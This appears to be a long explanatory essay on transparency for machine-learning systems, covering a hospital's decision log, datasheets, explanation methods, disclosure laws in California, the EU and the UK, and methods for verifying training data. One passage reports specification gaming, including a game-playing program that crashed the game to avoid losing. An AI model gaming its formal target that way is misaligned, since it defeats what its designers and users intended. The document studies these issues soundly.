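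Disclosure can also help people manipulate the system. If clinics learn that the hospital's model predicts flare-ups recorded with a diagnosis code, some might use that code for milder episodes to get their patients into the programme. Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't prevent this, because clinics only need to know what the model predicts. The hospital could check for this by comparing a sample of codes with patients' notes each year, which would also help with its labelling problem.

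The most serious difficulty is that people may invent reasons for a decision after making it. In the imagined lawsuit, the engineer could have made up an explanation, such as that social media predicts repayment because people's friends tend to resemble them financially. This might sound convincing and have nothing to do with why her team used the data. A written log can also contain invented reasons, especially if the people writing it expect lawyers to read it.

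Writing entries as the work happens reduces the problem. Partnership on AI suggests that teams answer the questions before they build anything, to record what they intend, and again later, to record what they did. If the hospital's plan listed accuracy as the main measure and its final log listed equal miss rates, an auditor would know to ask what had changed. A published hash, like the root in FG-Trac, could prove that an entry existed before launch and that nobody had rewritten it. Neither method can prove that the stated reason was the real one. Auditors can interview several people separately and compare their accounts with the software's logs, which at least makes a false story harder to maintain.

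Engineers who keep honest records also need some protection. If managers punish one for writing "software default", the next will write something more impressive. In the lawsuit example, the record of tests was the lender's best defence, which gives companies that decide carefully a good reason to keep records. Companies that made careless decisions still have a reason not to.

### Who should see which parts

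Many of these problems are easier to manage if different readers get different amounts of detail. Partnership on AI notes that a non-technical page may suit an ordinary consumer but would be no use for auditing a high-stakes system. Selbst and Barocas discuss an arrangement modelled on environmental impact statements, in which an organisation publishes a draft of its reasoning, takes comments, then publishes a final version. They also discuss keeping the document private until a regulator or court asks for it.

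The hospital could combine them. Its public page would explain what the model predicts, what nurses see, how many high-need patients the model misses in each group, and how to ask for a review. Auditors would get the full decision log, the test results for rejected models, and permission to interview staff. Regulators would get all of this, plus access to the raw logs and the power to demand anything missing.

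The hospital might withhold the most awkward entries from the public. It could reduce this risk by publishing the title and date of every entry, including those whose contents it withholds. A patients' group that saw an entry called "Threshold" could then ask what was in it, or ask the regulator to look. If the hospital had also published a hash of the full log at launch, the regulator could check that it was reading the same log.

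## Would a complete record reveal a system's values and effects?

If the hospital's decision log had no gaps and every reason in it was sincere, a regulator who read it would learn what the hospital was trying to do and which options it rejected. She might still not know which patients the system serves worst, because a system can favour some people over others without anyone deciding that it should.

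### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022), the philosopher Rune Nyrup sets three conditions for useful disclosure. Openness means the right audience can get the information, and comprehensibility means this audience can understand and use it. Both depend on explicitness, which means the people disclosing the information are aware of it and can put it into words. Even a court order cannot make a company publish something that none of its staff has noticed.

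Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, point out that datasheets and model cards have room for ethical considerations but give no specific guidance on how to identify an ethical issue. They cite Shklovski and Némethy, who found that technical people in both universities and companies struggle to identify such issues. This difficulty may partly explain why five of the practitioners who tried out datasheets saw no task for which their dataset was unsuitable.

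Metzen's *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* distinguishes three degrees of openness: disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and giving people a way to criticise it. Metzen argues that each can backfire in its own way.

Nyrup also divides transparency by what people disclose. Epistemic transparency covers the uncertainties in a decision and the justification for it. The philosopher Gregor Betz has proposed an ideal version for science, in which scientists work out the consequences of as many options as they can and leave the choice to others. The hospital would struggle to do this, because three targets, two models, ten thresholds and three screens make 180 versions of the system. Even if somebody tested them all, few patients could make sense of the results.

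Retrospective value transparency covers the values that motivated or influenced a decision. Prospective value transparency covers how relying on the decision might affect things people care about, and which values would justify relying on it. A statement of who funded a model is retrospective and gives a patient at best an indirect clue about whether the model will overlook her. The hospital could provide prospective transparency without explaining how the model works. If it knew that people who rarely see a doctor are more likely to be overlooked, it could tell patients that.

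Datasheets and decision logs contain some of each kind.

| Kind of transparency | In a datasheet | In the hospital's decision log |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Known errors, missing data, how the creators drew the sample | Test results, the nurses' check of 200 patients' notes |
| Retrospective | Why the creators made the dataset and who paid for it | Reasons, rejected options, who decided |
| Prospective | Possible harms, uses to avoid | People affected |

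The log is partly based on Selbst and Barocas's proposal, which is mainly retrospective. The log's prospective entries, however, are forecasts, so when the hospital recorded who would lose out from choosing model B, it could list only the people it had thought of.

### Where records of reasons work and where they fail

Developers' reasons are most informative about problem formulation. For example, the firm that wants to predict who will do a job well could have managers judge applicants' teamwork from their CVs, or it could train the model on employees' sales figures. Sales figures are easy to measure but cover only part of the job. The managers' judgements come closer to what the firm wants, but they may be inconsistent or prejudiced.

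Nyrup thinks that asking developers why they chose one option over the other, and what drawbacks they saw, should reveal most of the values involved, even if the developers never thought of the choice as an ethical one. If the health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had come with a log listing "spending" next to two rejected measures of illness, any hospital considering the tool would have had an obvious reason to ask why the developers chose spending.

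Such records are only partly adequate for judging the risk of error. The hospital can record that it counted an overlooked patient as five times as bad as a false alarm, or that it chose model B because the miss rates were equal. But both the weights and the miss rates depend on the labels being correct. Suppose somebody read every patient's notes and found 35 more high-need patients whom the diagnosis codes had hidden, 5 in group one and 30 in group two, none of whom model B had flagged. The model would then have missed 25 of 55 high-need patients in group one (45%) and 50 of 80 in group two (63%). The hospital's log would accurately record that it chose B to treat the groups equally, but the groups would not be getting equal treatment.

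Finding such errors takes independent data, ideally on what happened to people afterwards. ProPublica's journalists, for example, checked whether people COMPAS had rated as high or low risk went on to commit new crimes. When a check like this finds a harm, investigators can often trace it to a particular decision, and good records make that much easier. But reading the developers' reasons won't reveal a harm they couldn't have foreseen.

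Records of reasons are least useful for specification gaming, in which a system meets its formal target in a way its designers didn't want. One program that learned to play a computer game found a bug that let it crash the game just before losing. Nyrup gives a medical example, in which a system for classifying skin lesions learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy because malignant lesions in its training pictures were more likely to have one next to them.

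If the developers of such a system had kept a perfect log, it would include their aim of catching cancer early, how they got their labels, and how heavily they penalised a missed cancer. It would have no entry about rulers, because nobody had made a decision about them.

An ordinary test might not have revealed the problem either, since the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. Suppose the test set had 100 malignant lesions and 900 benign ones, and 90 lesions in each group were photographed with a ruler. A program that only looked for rulers would find 90% of the cancers and classify 90% of all the pictures correctly. It would miss every cancer in a clinic that never used rulers and flag every patient in a clinic that always did.

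A datasheet could have helped here. If the creators had mentioned that some lesions had a ruler beside them, a suspicious developer might have covered the rulers and tested the model again. But the creators would have had to pick out the ruler as worth mentioning from everything that varies between pictures, including the lighting, the camera and the hair around the lesion.

A ruler is plainly irrelevant once someone notices it, but Nyrup suggests that a system could also settle on a reasonable interpretation of its goal that nobody chose. A model could reach 90% accuracy at the hospital by spotting lung disease very well and kidney disease rather poorly. The hospital would in effect be giving lung patients priority. Some doctors might defend that, but nobody would have decided it, so the log couldn't contain the reason for it.

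### Explanations of single predictions

Many researchers have tried to solve this problem with software that explains individual predictions. For a picture, the software may produce a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the result. For a patient's record, it may rank the facts that mattered most. It may also give a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "the model would have flagged her if she had made one more emergency visit."

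A heatmap might well have exposed the model's reliance on the ruler, because a doctor who saw the ruler highlighted would know at once that something was wrong. But if the model had relied on how the flash reflected off the skin, the heatmap would have highlighted the lesion itself and looked reassuring. Nyrup observes that people use these models partly because they find patterns nobody knew about. Often, then, nobody can say whether a highlighted feature should matter.

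Counterfactuals are easier to understand, but they describe only a few of the possible changes. One more emergency visit might have put the patient who scored 0.4963 over the threshold. But a similar patient might need a different change, so it would be a mistake to conclude that visits generally decide the result. The first patient also wouldn't learn why the hospital predicts flare-ups, why the threshold is 0.5, or how often the model misses people like her. Even a thousand such explanations wouldn't reveal the miss rate, because calculating it requires knowing which of those patients really had high need.

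Mei and colleagues prefer counterfactuals to heatmaps. If a counterfactual shows that a different race would have changed a decision, for example, the discrimination is obvious. They consider explanations based on mere correlation, including influence scores like those FG-Trac calculates for training examples, to be of "dubious honesty" when given to ordinary users. Such explanations are useful to experts looking for faults, but a company could also use them to persuade critics to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Some systems instead generate a written rationale, which is easier to read but isn't guaranteed to be correct.

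Explanations also may not improve decisions. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, cite experiments in which clear models did not help people make better decisions. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects on political grounds that counterfactuals and transparency both promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. A patient who receives a counterfactual, for example, has to take the hospital's word that it is the relevant one.

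### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of the transparency ideal. They reject two assumptions behind most calls for transparency, that people who can see a system will understand it and that people who understand it can govern it.

According to Ananny and Crawford, even engineers with total access to image-recognition systems like the one in Google's photo app could not say precisely where the problems arose. When the app labelled Black people as "gorillas", the usual explanation was that the training data had too few Black faces, but Google's system had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs. A datasheet that counted faces by race would have supported the usual explanation, whether or not it was right.

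Systems also change, so someone with an algorithm's source code and all its training and test data would know only how it worked at one moment. It may soon behave differently if it continues to learn or gains new users and settings.

Understanding a system also doesn't give people control over it. Exposure can shame organisations into behaving better only if shame can hurt them. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which had so far been powerful enough to resist calls for transparency. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at how code, people and institutions work together, instead of inside it. For the hospital, that would mean studying model B along with the nurses' workload, the wording on their screen and the limit of 80 places.

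Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a decision log. The log covers the screen and the staff as well as the code, and with dated entries and version numbers an investigator could reconstruct how the system worked on a given date. Records are also useful despite the trouble Google's engineers had, because an investigator who knows which data and settings went into each version can change them one at a time and see whether the fault disappears.

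The point about power is harder to answer. A patient who learns from a log that the head of nursing chose the words "high need" knows whom to question, but also needs some way to make the head of nursing reply. *Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience for what its owners disclose.

Transparency has worked when its audience could use it. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform where many dataset creators hire annotators, kept its workers from sharing information about their jobs. Irani and Silberman responded with Turkopticon, a tool that showed workers how the people commissioning jobs behaved, especially those who treated workers badly. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, Turkopticon helped workers act together to get better jobs. The information was much simpler than a datasheet, and workers could use it immediately.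 Murray-Rust and colleagues use "meaningful transparency" only for disclosures that someone can produce, that relate to people's own lives, and that make action possible.

Corbett and Denton question transparency as a goal in their 2023 paper *Interrogating the T in FAccT* (FAccT is a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency). Citing them, Murray-Rust and colleagues say that AI researchers often discuss transparency without regard to earlier critical work on it, and that transparency, unlike technical explanation, has a social and political side. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an earlier edition of the index that scores AI companies, cites them for the view that transparency is far from sufficient and may not bring about the desired change. The index paper also discusses "transparency-washing", in which a company's enthusiasm for disclosure distracts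 people from questions about its power.

A hospital that publishes its 40% miss rate achieves disclosure without helping any of the patients it missed. Publication might even make their position worse. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that organisations can use transparency to shift accountability onto users, many of whom lack the training to interpret the information. The hospital could tell an overlooked patient that the threshold was on its website and that she should have asked for a review.

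The miss rate is still worth disclosing, because a patients' group that wants the hospital to lower it needs to know what it is, and so does a journalist or a court. But a disclosure should be judged by what people manage to do with it rather than by how many fields in a form were completed.

### When experts must give public reasons

Keeping a record of work can change how people do it. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people who expect the public to read their reasons will be tempted to invent presentable ones. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't assess, and sometimes on trained perceptions that they can't put into words. A skilled paediatrician, for example, may see at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention. Experts who have to justify everything in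 terms the public can follow may stop using this sort of knowledge.

Nguyen distinguishes three effects: deception, limitation and guidance. Suppose the hospital requires a written reason whenever a nurse overrides model B, and a nurse has a strong feeling that an unflagged patient is in trouble. She could make up a reason that fits the form, which would be deception. She could limit her overrides to cases where she has a real reason that the form accepts, which would be limitation. Under guidance, she would come to look only for what the form accepts, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of her experience.

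Nguyen's paper takes its examples from sociologists and anthropologists. Members of the US Congress who suspected the national arts agency of favouritism complained that the plays it funded had sold few tickets, because non-experts could check ticket sales. The State Department rated other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing. Administrators at American law schools at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other aims, but within a decade most seem to have made the rankings their main goal.

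In all these cases, outsiders were judging experts by a number. A decision log written in ordinary sentences should distort people's work less. The risk of distortion is greater with a transparency index, where a company can earn points by disclosing whatever is easiest, and with any single measure of fairness. The hospital's steering group may have liked equal miss rates partly because they are easy to defend in public. If doctors had a sound but complicated reason to prefer model A, the group might have rejected that reason.

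Nguyen still thinks transparency is often reasonable and sometimes necessary, especially where the stakes are high and corruption is likely, and he accepts that it exposes bias and error. He also considers scrutiny by fellow experts less intrusive than public scrutiny, which is another reason to give auditors the full log and the public a shorter account.

His objection is also strong for only some of the log's entries, such as a nurse's hunch about a patient. It is much weaker for the choice of target variable or threshold, because technical training gives a developer no special insight into how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one sick patient. For hunches, the hospital could let nurses write "clinical judgement" on the form and check later how those patients got on. This would assess nurses by their results while leaving them free to use what they know.

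### What testing and monitoring add

The hospital can check the model in the same way, by finding out what happens to patients rather than asking the developers what they intended. It could take a random sample of 200 of the 880 patients whom model B didn't flag and have nurses assess them. If the diagnosis codes are right and only 40 of the 880 have high need, the nurses should find about 9 such patients in the sample. If the codes missed another 35, the nurses should find about 17. At fifteen minutes per patient, the check would take 50 hours. No document written before the check could have included the result, because nobody knew it.

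Measuring whether the programme helps patients is harder. If extra care works, patients who get it will have fewer flare-ups, and the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms. The hospital needs to compare these patients with similar ones who didn't get the care. It has 120 flagged patients and only 80 places, so it could fill the places by lottery and follow the other 40 as well. Some doctors would object to leaving this to chance, particularly if they could tell which of the 120 were sickest.

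Testing has to continue after launch because conditions change. A new clinic may bring in patients with different illnesses, or doctors may start using the diagnosis codes differently. Repeating the sample every few months would show whether the miss rate was drifting. It would also show the effect of things developers don't control, such as nurses who stop reading the list when the ward is busy. *CounterFAccTual* (Gansky and Mcdonald, 2022) criticises research on fairness and transparency for disregarding failures in implementation, which disproportionately harm communities that are already marginalised.

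People can also monitor a model without understanding its inner workings. Nyrup discusses computer scientist Joshua Kroll's view that people can always understand a technology at a higher level, through its goals and design and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. The hospital can set a standard, such as missing no more than a third of high-need patients in either group, and check whether model B meets it. Model B missed 40% of high-need patients in each group in the original test, so it would not meet that standard.

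Once monitoring finds a problem, the records become useful again. If the nurses found 17 high-need patients in the sample instead of 9, an investigator without a log would have to consider the data, the weights, the threshold and the rounding rule. With the log, she could start from the labelling entry, which mentions flare-ups without a code, and ask the head of data whether the labelling decision still seemed right.

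Tests also miss things, because they measure only what somebody thought to measure. Nyrup accepts that a surprising solution may have effects too subtle for anyone to recognise as harm. Yurrita and colleagues complain that audits concentrate on biases that are easy to quantify and rely on machine-learning specialists, who can miss problems that arise only in use. They want people with other points of view to take part in audits. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues urge auditors to recognise their privilege in deciding which standards and concerns are relevant. If the hospital's engineers draw up the list of tests, they will probably include accuracy, miss rates and false alarms, but a patient might want to know whether people who get an unexpected call about their "high need" are frightened or start avoiding the hospital.

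## What must developers disclose by law, and does anyone check it?

Most of the documents described so far, including the hospital's decision log, are voluntary. California and the European Union now require the makers of chatbots, image generators and similar systems to publish information about their training data. The published information mostly concerns data collection, which datasheets already cover. European law also requires fuller records of later decisions for some systems, but few people outside the company and the government can read them.

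### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, even a free one, to post a summary of the system's training data online. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the bill's main sponsor wanted to help consumers compare competing systems and decide whether to trust them.

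The current wording, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve items. The table compares them with the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all the company's systems in five paragraphs.

| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers |
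| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, which may be a range | Trillions of tokens (words or parts of words, and their equivalents in other media) |
| Types of data or labels | Text, image, audio and audiovisual |
| Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright"; some are in the public domain |
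| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Partners give access to some data |
| Whether they include personal information | Some may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some may |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the data were collected | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| When the developer first used them | 2021 |
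| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

Readers of this page can't identify any dataset or website that OpenAI used. Even the dates are hard to interpret. OpenAI released its GPT-3 model in 2020, so "2021" presumably refers only to the systems the law covers.

Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the items one by one. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, points out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, disclosed that it collects public web pages with its own crawler, a program that visits and copies websites. But neither company identified specific datasets.

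Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* is the harshest review. In the disclosure, Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for collection dates, but Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest public model at the time. The disclosure also didn't mention the printed books Anthropic had bought and scanned, unless "third-party providers" was meant to include them.

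An AI detector classified the whole document as machine-written, but another of Johnston's tests matters more. Johnston gave Claude the text of the law and asked for a vague disclosure for an imaginary company, and Claude produced similar documents, some with nearly identical phrases. Readers can't learn much about a company from a disclosure that someone could write without knowing anything about that company.

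The law's history explains some of this vagueness. Shen and colleagues traced the bill through the California legislature in 2024. Industry groups objected that it would expose trade secrets, and legislators reduced "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and exact counts to general ranges. They also limited the law to generative AI, so it does not cover a model that only scores job applications, like the one in the hiring example. The California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, had been worried about AI systems that assess employees and job applicants.

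### The same companies on a European form

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and many other products. They must publish a summary of their training content on a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". The form has tick boxes for size, separate sections for each kind of source, and questions about copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

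OpenAI and Anthropic have answered both governments, so we can see what difference a fixed form makes. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ticked "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text. That is over ten thousand billion, so "billions" in the California document gave readers the wrong idea of the scale. The European form also has a box for any other sources, where Anthropic wrote that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts", probably meaning the scanned books.

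OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is also more informative than the company's California page. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated synthetic data. According to the summary, OpenAI considered a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude.

The form works less well where companies can answer in their own words. One field is for a summary of the most relevant domain names that the company crawled. OpenAI listed kinds of website, such as patent repositories and legal resources, but named no domains. Anthropic did much the same, adding that the sites included some ending in .com, .org and .net. When asked whether it had licensing agreements with copyright owners, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no".

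OpenAI's two documents also seem inconsistent. In the California document, the company stated that it started collecting data in about 2018, but the European summary gives the collection period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to pages that somebody else had collected, but neither document explains the difference.

Enforcement seems to have greatly increased the number of summaries. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website by the same team, listed 80. OpenAI's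 *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model came out.

Quality has not risen in the same way. The AI Accountability Lab has graded 64 of the summaries, and 15 got a B or better for transparency. None of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The best grades went to small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The lab grades by its own criteria, but anyone can read the summaries and compare them.

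The lab also found no summary for 46 models that appear to need one. Four are from IBM, which scored highest in the voluntary transparency index. IBM may well have published the same facts elsewhere, but a photographer who wants to check several companies' models would still have to find each company's documents and work out how they compare, which a common form should make unnecessary.

### Records that only some people can read

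Neither public summary covers how developers chose a model or what users see. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the most demanding rules for those decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The hiring firm's system would be on this list.

Whoever sells such a system must prepare technical documentation. Annex IV of the act lists the required contents, which include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, how the developers tested it, and a basic description of the user interface. The annex uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data, which should cover where the data came from and how people labelled them. The seller of the hiring system would therefore have to record that the system predicts managers'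 ratings and explain why. The annex doesn't clearly require a list of the models that the seller rejected, though a good explanation of the design choices would mention some.

This documentation is for the authorities and, for some products, the independent bodies that certify them. The employer gets a shorter document, the instructions for use, which covers the system's accuracy, its known risks, how to interpret its output and how staff should supervise it. A rejected applicant gets neither. She may be entitled to have the employer explain the system's role in the decision, but she has to know enough to ask.

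The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The Commission originally proposed that they apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep confidential technical documentation, and that duty already applies.

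The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers government bodies, not the companies that supply them. A department publishes a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains why the department uses the tool and which alternatives it considered. Unlike the other public documents, it also describes what information the tool gives officials and in what form, how they review its results, and how a member of the public can appeal.

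The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than an act of Parliament. Compliance was slow at first, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. Without a full list of the tools in use, no one can tell from a count how many records are missing.

| Pipeline stage | AB 2013 | EU public summary | EU high-risk documents | UK standard |
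|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | How the data serve the purpose | Little | Purpose and what the system optimises | Purpose and alternatives |
| Collection | Broad sources and dates | Sources by type, sizes, crawlers | Origin and selection of data | Description of data |
| Labelling | Types of labels | Little | Labelling procedures | Little |
| Model choice and training | Nothing | Nothing | Design choices and reasons | Type of model |
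| Testing | Data used for tests, but no results | Nothing | Methods and results | Some results |
| Output presentation | Nothing | Nothing | User interface and how to read the output | What officials see |
| Use and monitoring | Nothing | Nothing | Human oversight and monitoring | Human review and appeals |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | Authorities; buyers get the instructions | Anyone |

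### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data transparency tend to fail in three ways, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

The specification gap is a mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires. Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into two main levels, description and access. A developer can describe either the data themselves or the supply chain, which includes vendors, licences, consent and pay. There are three forms of access to the data. Membership access lets someone submit a work and learn whether it is in the training set, subset access provides a sample, and full access provides all the data.

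California law and the EU's public form require developers only to describe their training data. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained its image generator on her drawings can't find out from a statement that the data "may be protected by copyright." She needs a way to check whether the dataset contains specific works, and no current law on training data requires developers to provide one. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the public needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

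An enforcement gap exists when the law requires disclosure but nobody checks it. Supporters of AI transparency often compare it to the nutrition labels on food, and Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt because enforcement of those labels is weak. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% gave the wrong amounts of vitamins A and C. The agency later gave up random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law doesn't let consumers sue over a false label, but it does let competitors. The juice company POM Wonderful, for instance, sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice.

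Checking a training dataset is harder than checking a can of soup, which a regulator can send to a laboratory. Government agencies also have few AI specialists.

The penalties also differ. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AB 2013 sets no penalties, so California would probably have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to decide what counts as one violation. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Private citizens can sue only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which would be hard to show.

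Companies may therefore have good reason to be vague. An honest list of sources could help copyright owners sue, and a few penalties of $2,500 are small compared with the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims about its training data.

Europe has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and, if necessary, restrict the sale of those models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies. Providers of the most capable models, which the act treats as a possible risk to society, got additional questions. The office also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The AI Accountability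 Lab reports that the office is also investigating the public summaries. It is too early to tell whether the office will fine anyone for a poor summary.

Even accurate disclosures can leave an impact gap, because they may not change what anyone does. Few consumers will read a long account of data sources, and those who do may have no alternative, since most large developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also satisfy a rule without changing their practices. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company runs little risk by declaring an allergen too often. Similarly, a statement that training data "may include personal information" protects the company whatever the data contain, but doesn't help customers identify and avoid systems trained on it.

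Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else. The graded list of European summaries is an example of such interpretation. It lets business customers easily compare suppliers, though there is little evidence so far that it has led any developer to change its data.

### What can outsiders verify?

Some checks need no special access. Comparing Anthropic's two documents was enough to show that "billions" was misleading. Court cases can reveal much more, because judges can order companies to hand over evidence. According to Johnston, litigation exposed Anthropic's use of pirated book collections, which its California document doesn't mention.

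An investigator who has access only to the model can try to make it reproduce a particular text. If a chatbot recites three pages of an obscure novel, its developer probably trained it on that novel or on something that quotes it at length. Reciting a short passage is weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which language models completed passages word for word by piecing them together from fragments, although the passages themselves were not in the training data. Failure to recite a text is even weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because a model can learn from a text, or even memorise it, without ever reproducing it on request.

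Another method, membership inference, uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. For a passage of *n* words, an investigator calculates

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word *i* after seeing the words before it. A low *L* means that the model found the passage predictable, perhaps because it had seen it in training. But a recipe or a legal notice is predictable anyway, so the investigator has to compare the passage with similar ones that the model can't have seen. These are hard to find when a developer has collected most of the internet.

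Even a fairly good test for whether a book was in the training data can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 books were in the data, and the test correctly flags 60 of them but also flags 10% of the other 900. It would flag 150 books, 90 of them wrongly. An author whose book was flagged would have reason to ask for better evidence, but the flag alone would be a poor basis for a lawsuit.

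Authors can prepare for a stronger test by planting a "canary", a unique string of characters, in their work before anyone collects it. Say an author generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one on every page of her website and keeps the other 999 secret. Later she measures *L* for all 1,000. If the model never trained on her pages, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest value, so that result would be convincing evidence of training. But the method works only for future training, and a developer might filter out strange strings. She would also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

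Methods like these can sometimes show that a company used something it didn't disclose, if the investigator knows what to look for, but they can't show that a disclosure is complete. Shen and colleagues conclude that even the general statements required in California, such as the approximate number of data points, are too broad to verify from a model alone.

Inspectors can make many more checks if they have access to the data and code. With the training set, they can count the examples, see whether it contains the test questions and search for a particular book. With the code, they can check that the filters the company described exist and work as claimed. But a simple search will miss a translated or paraphrased novel, even if the model learned the whole plot from it.

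The inspector also needs to know that she has the right dataset. A company could show her ten collections when it trained on only eight of them, plus two others that it didn't show her. To test whether the company used all ten, she can compare how predictable their contents are to the model with how predictable similar material from elsewhere is. Detecting the two hidden collections is much harder, because she doesn't know what they contain. A company could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its data before training, like the root hash in FG-Trac, and later prove that every training step used only those data. Methods for proving this exist, but they must become much more efficient to be usable on the largest models.

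Some claims cannot be checked by examining the model or the data, such as whether people gave consent or whether annotators earned what the company reported. Someone with first-hand knowledge has to come forward, so the AI Office's whistleblower channel may do more to verify these claims than any statistical test.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. In *xAI v. Bonta* (Rob Bonta is California's attorney general), xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found xAI unlikely to succeed on any of the three claims on the evidence so far, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. xAI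 appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force, and the appeal will settle only whether to suspend it while the main case continues.

The trade-secret claim depends on how much detail the law requires. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals which data to collect. This is plausible, because developers spend a lot of money finding out which data improve a model, and a competitor with the list could avoid much of that expense. The law also covers models built before it existed, when companies had more reason to expect confidentiality. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could help xAI. But if California accepts summaries as general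 as OpenAI's, xAI will find it hard to show that complying would reveal any secrets. xAI has posted a summary for California and others on the European form.

California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. If the attorney general later insisted on more detail, such as the names of datasets, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's claim would also be stronger.

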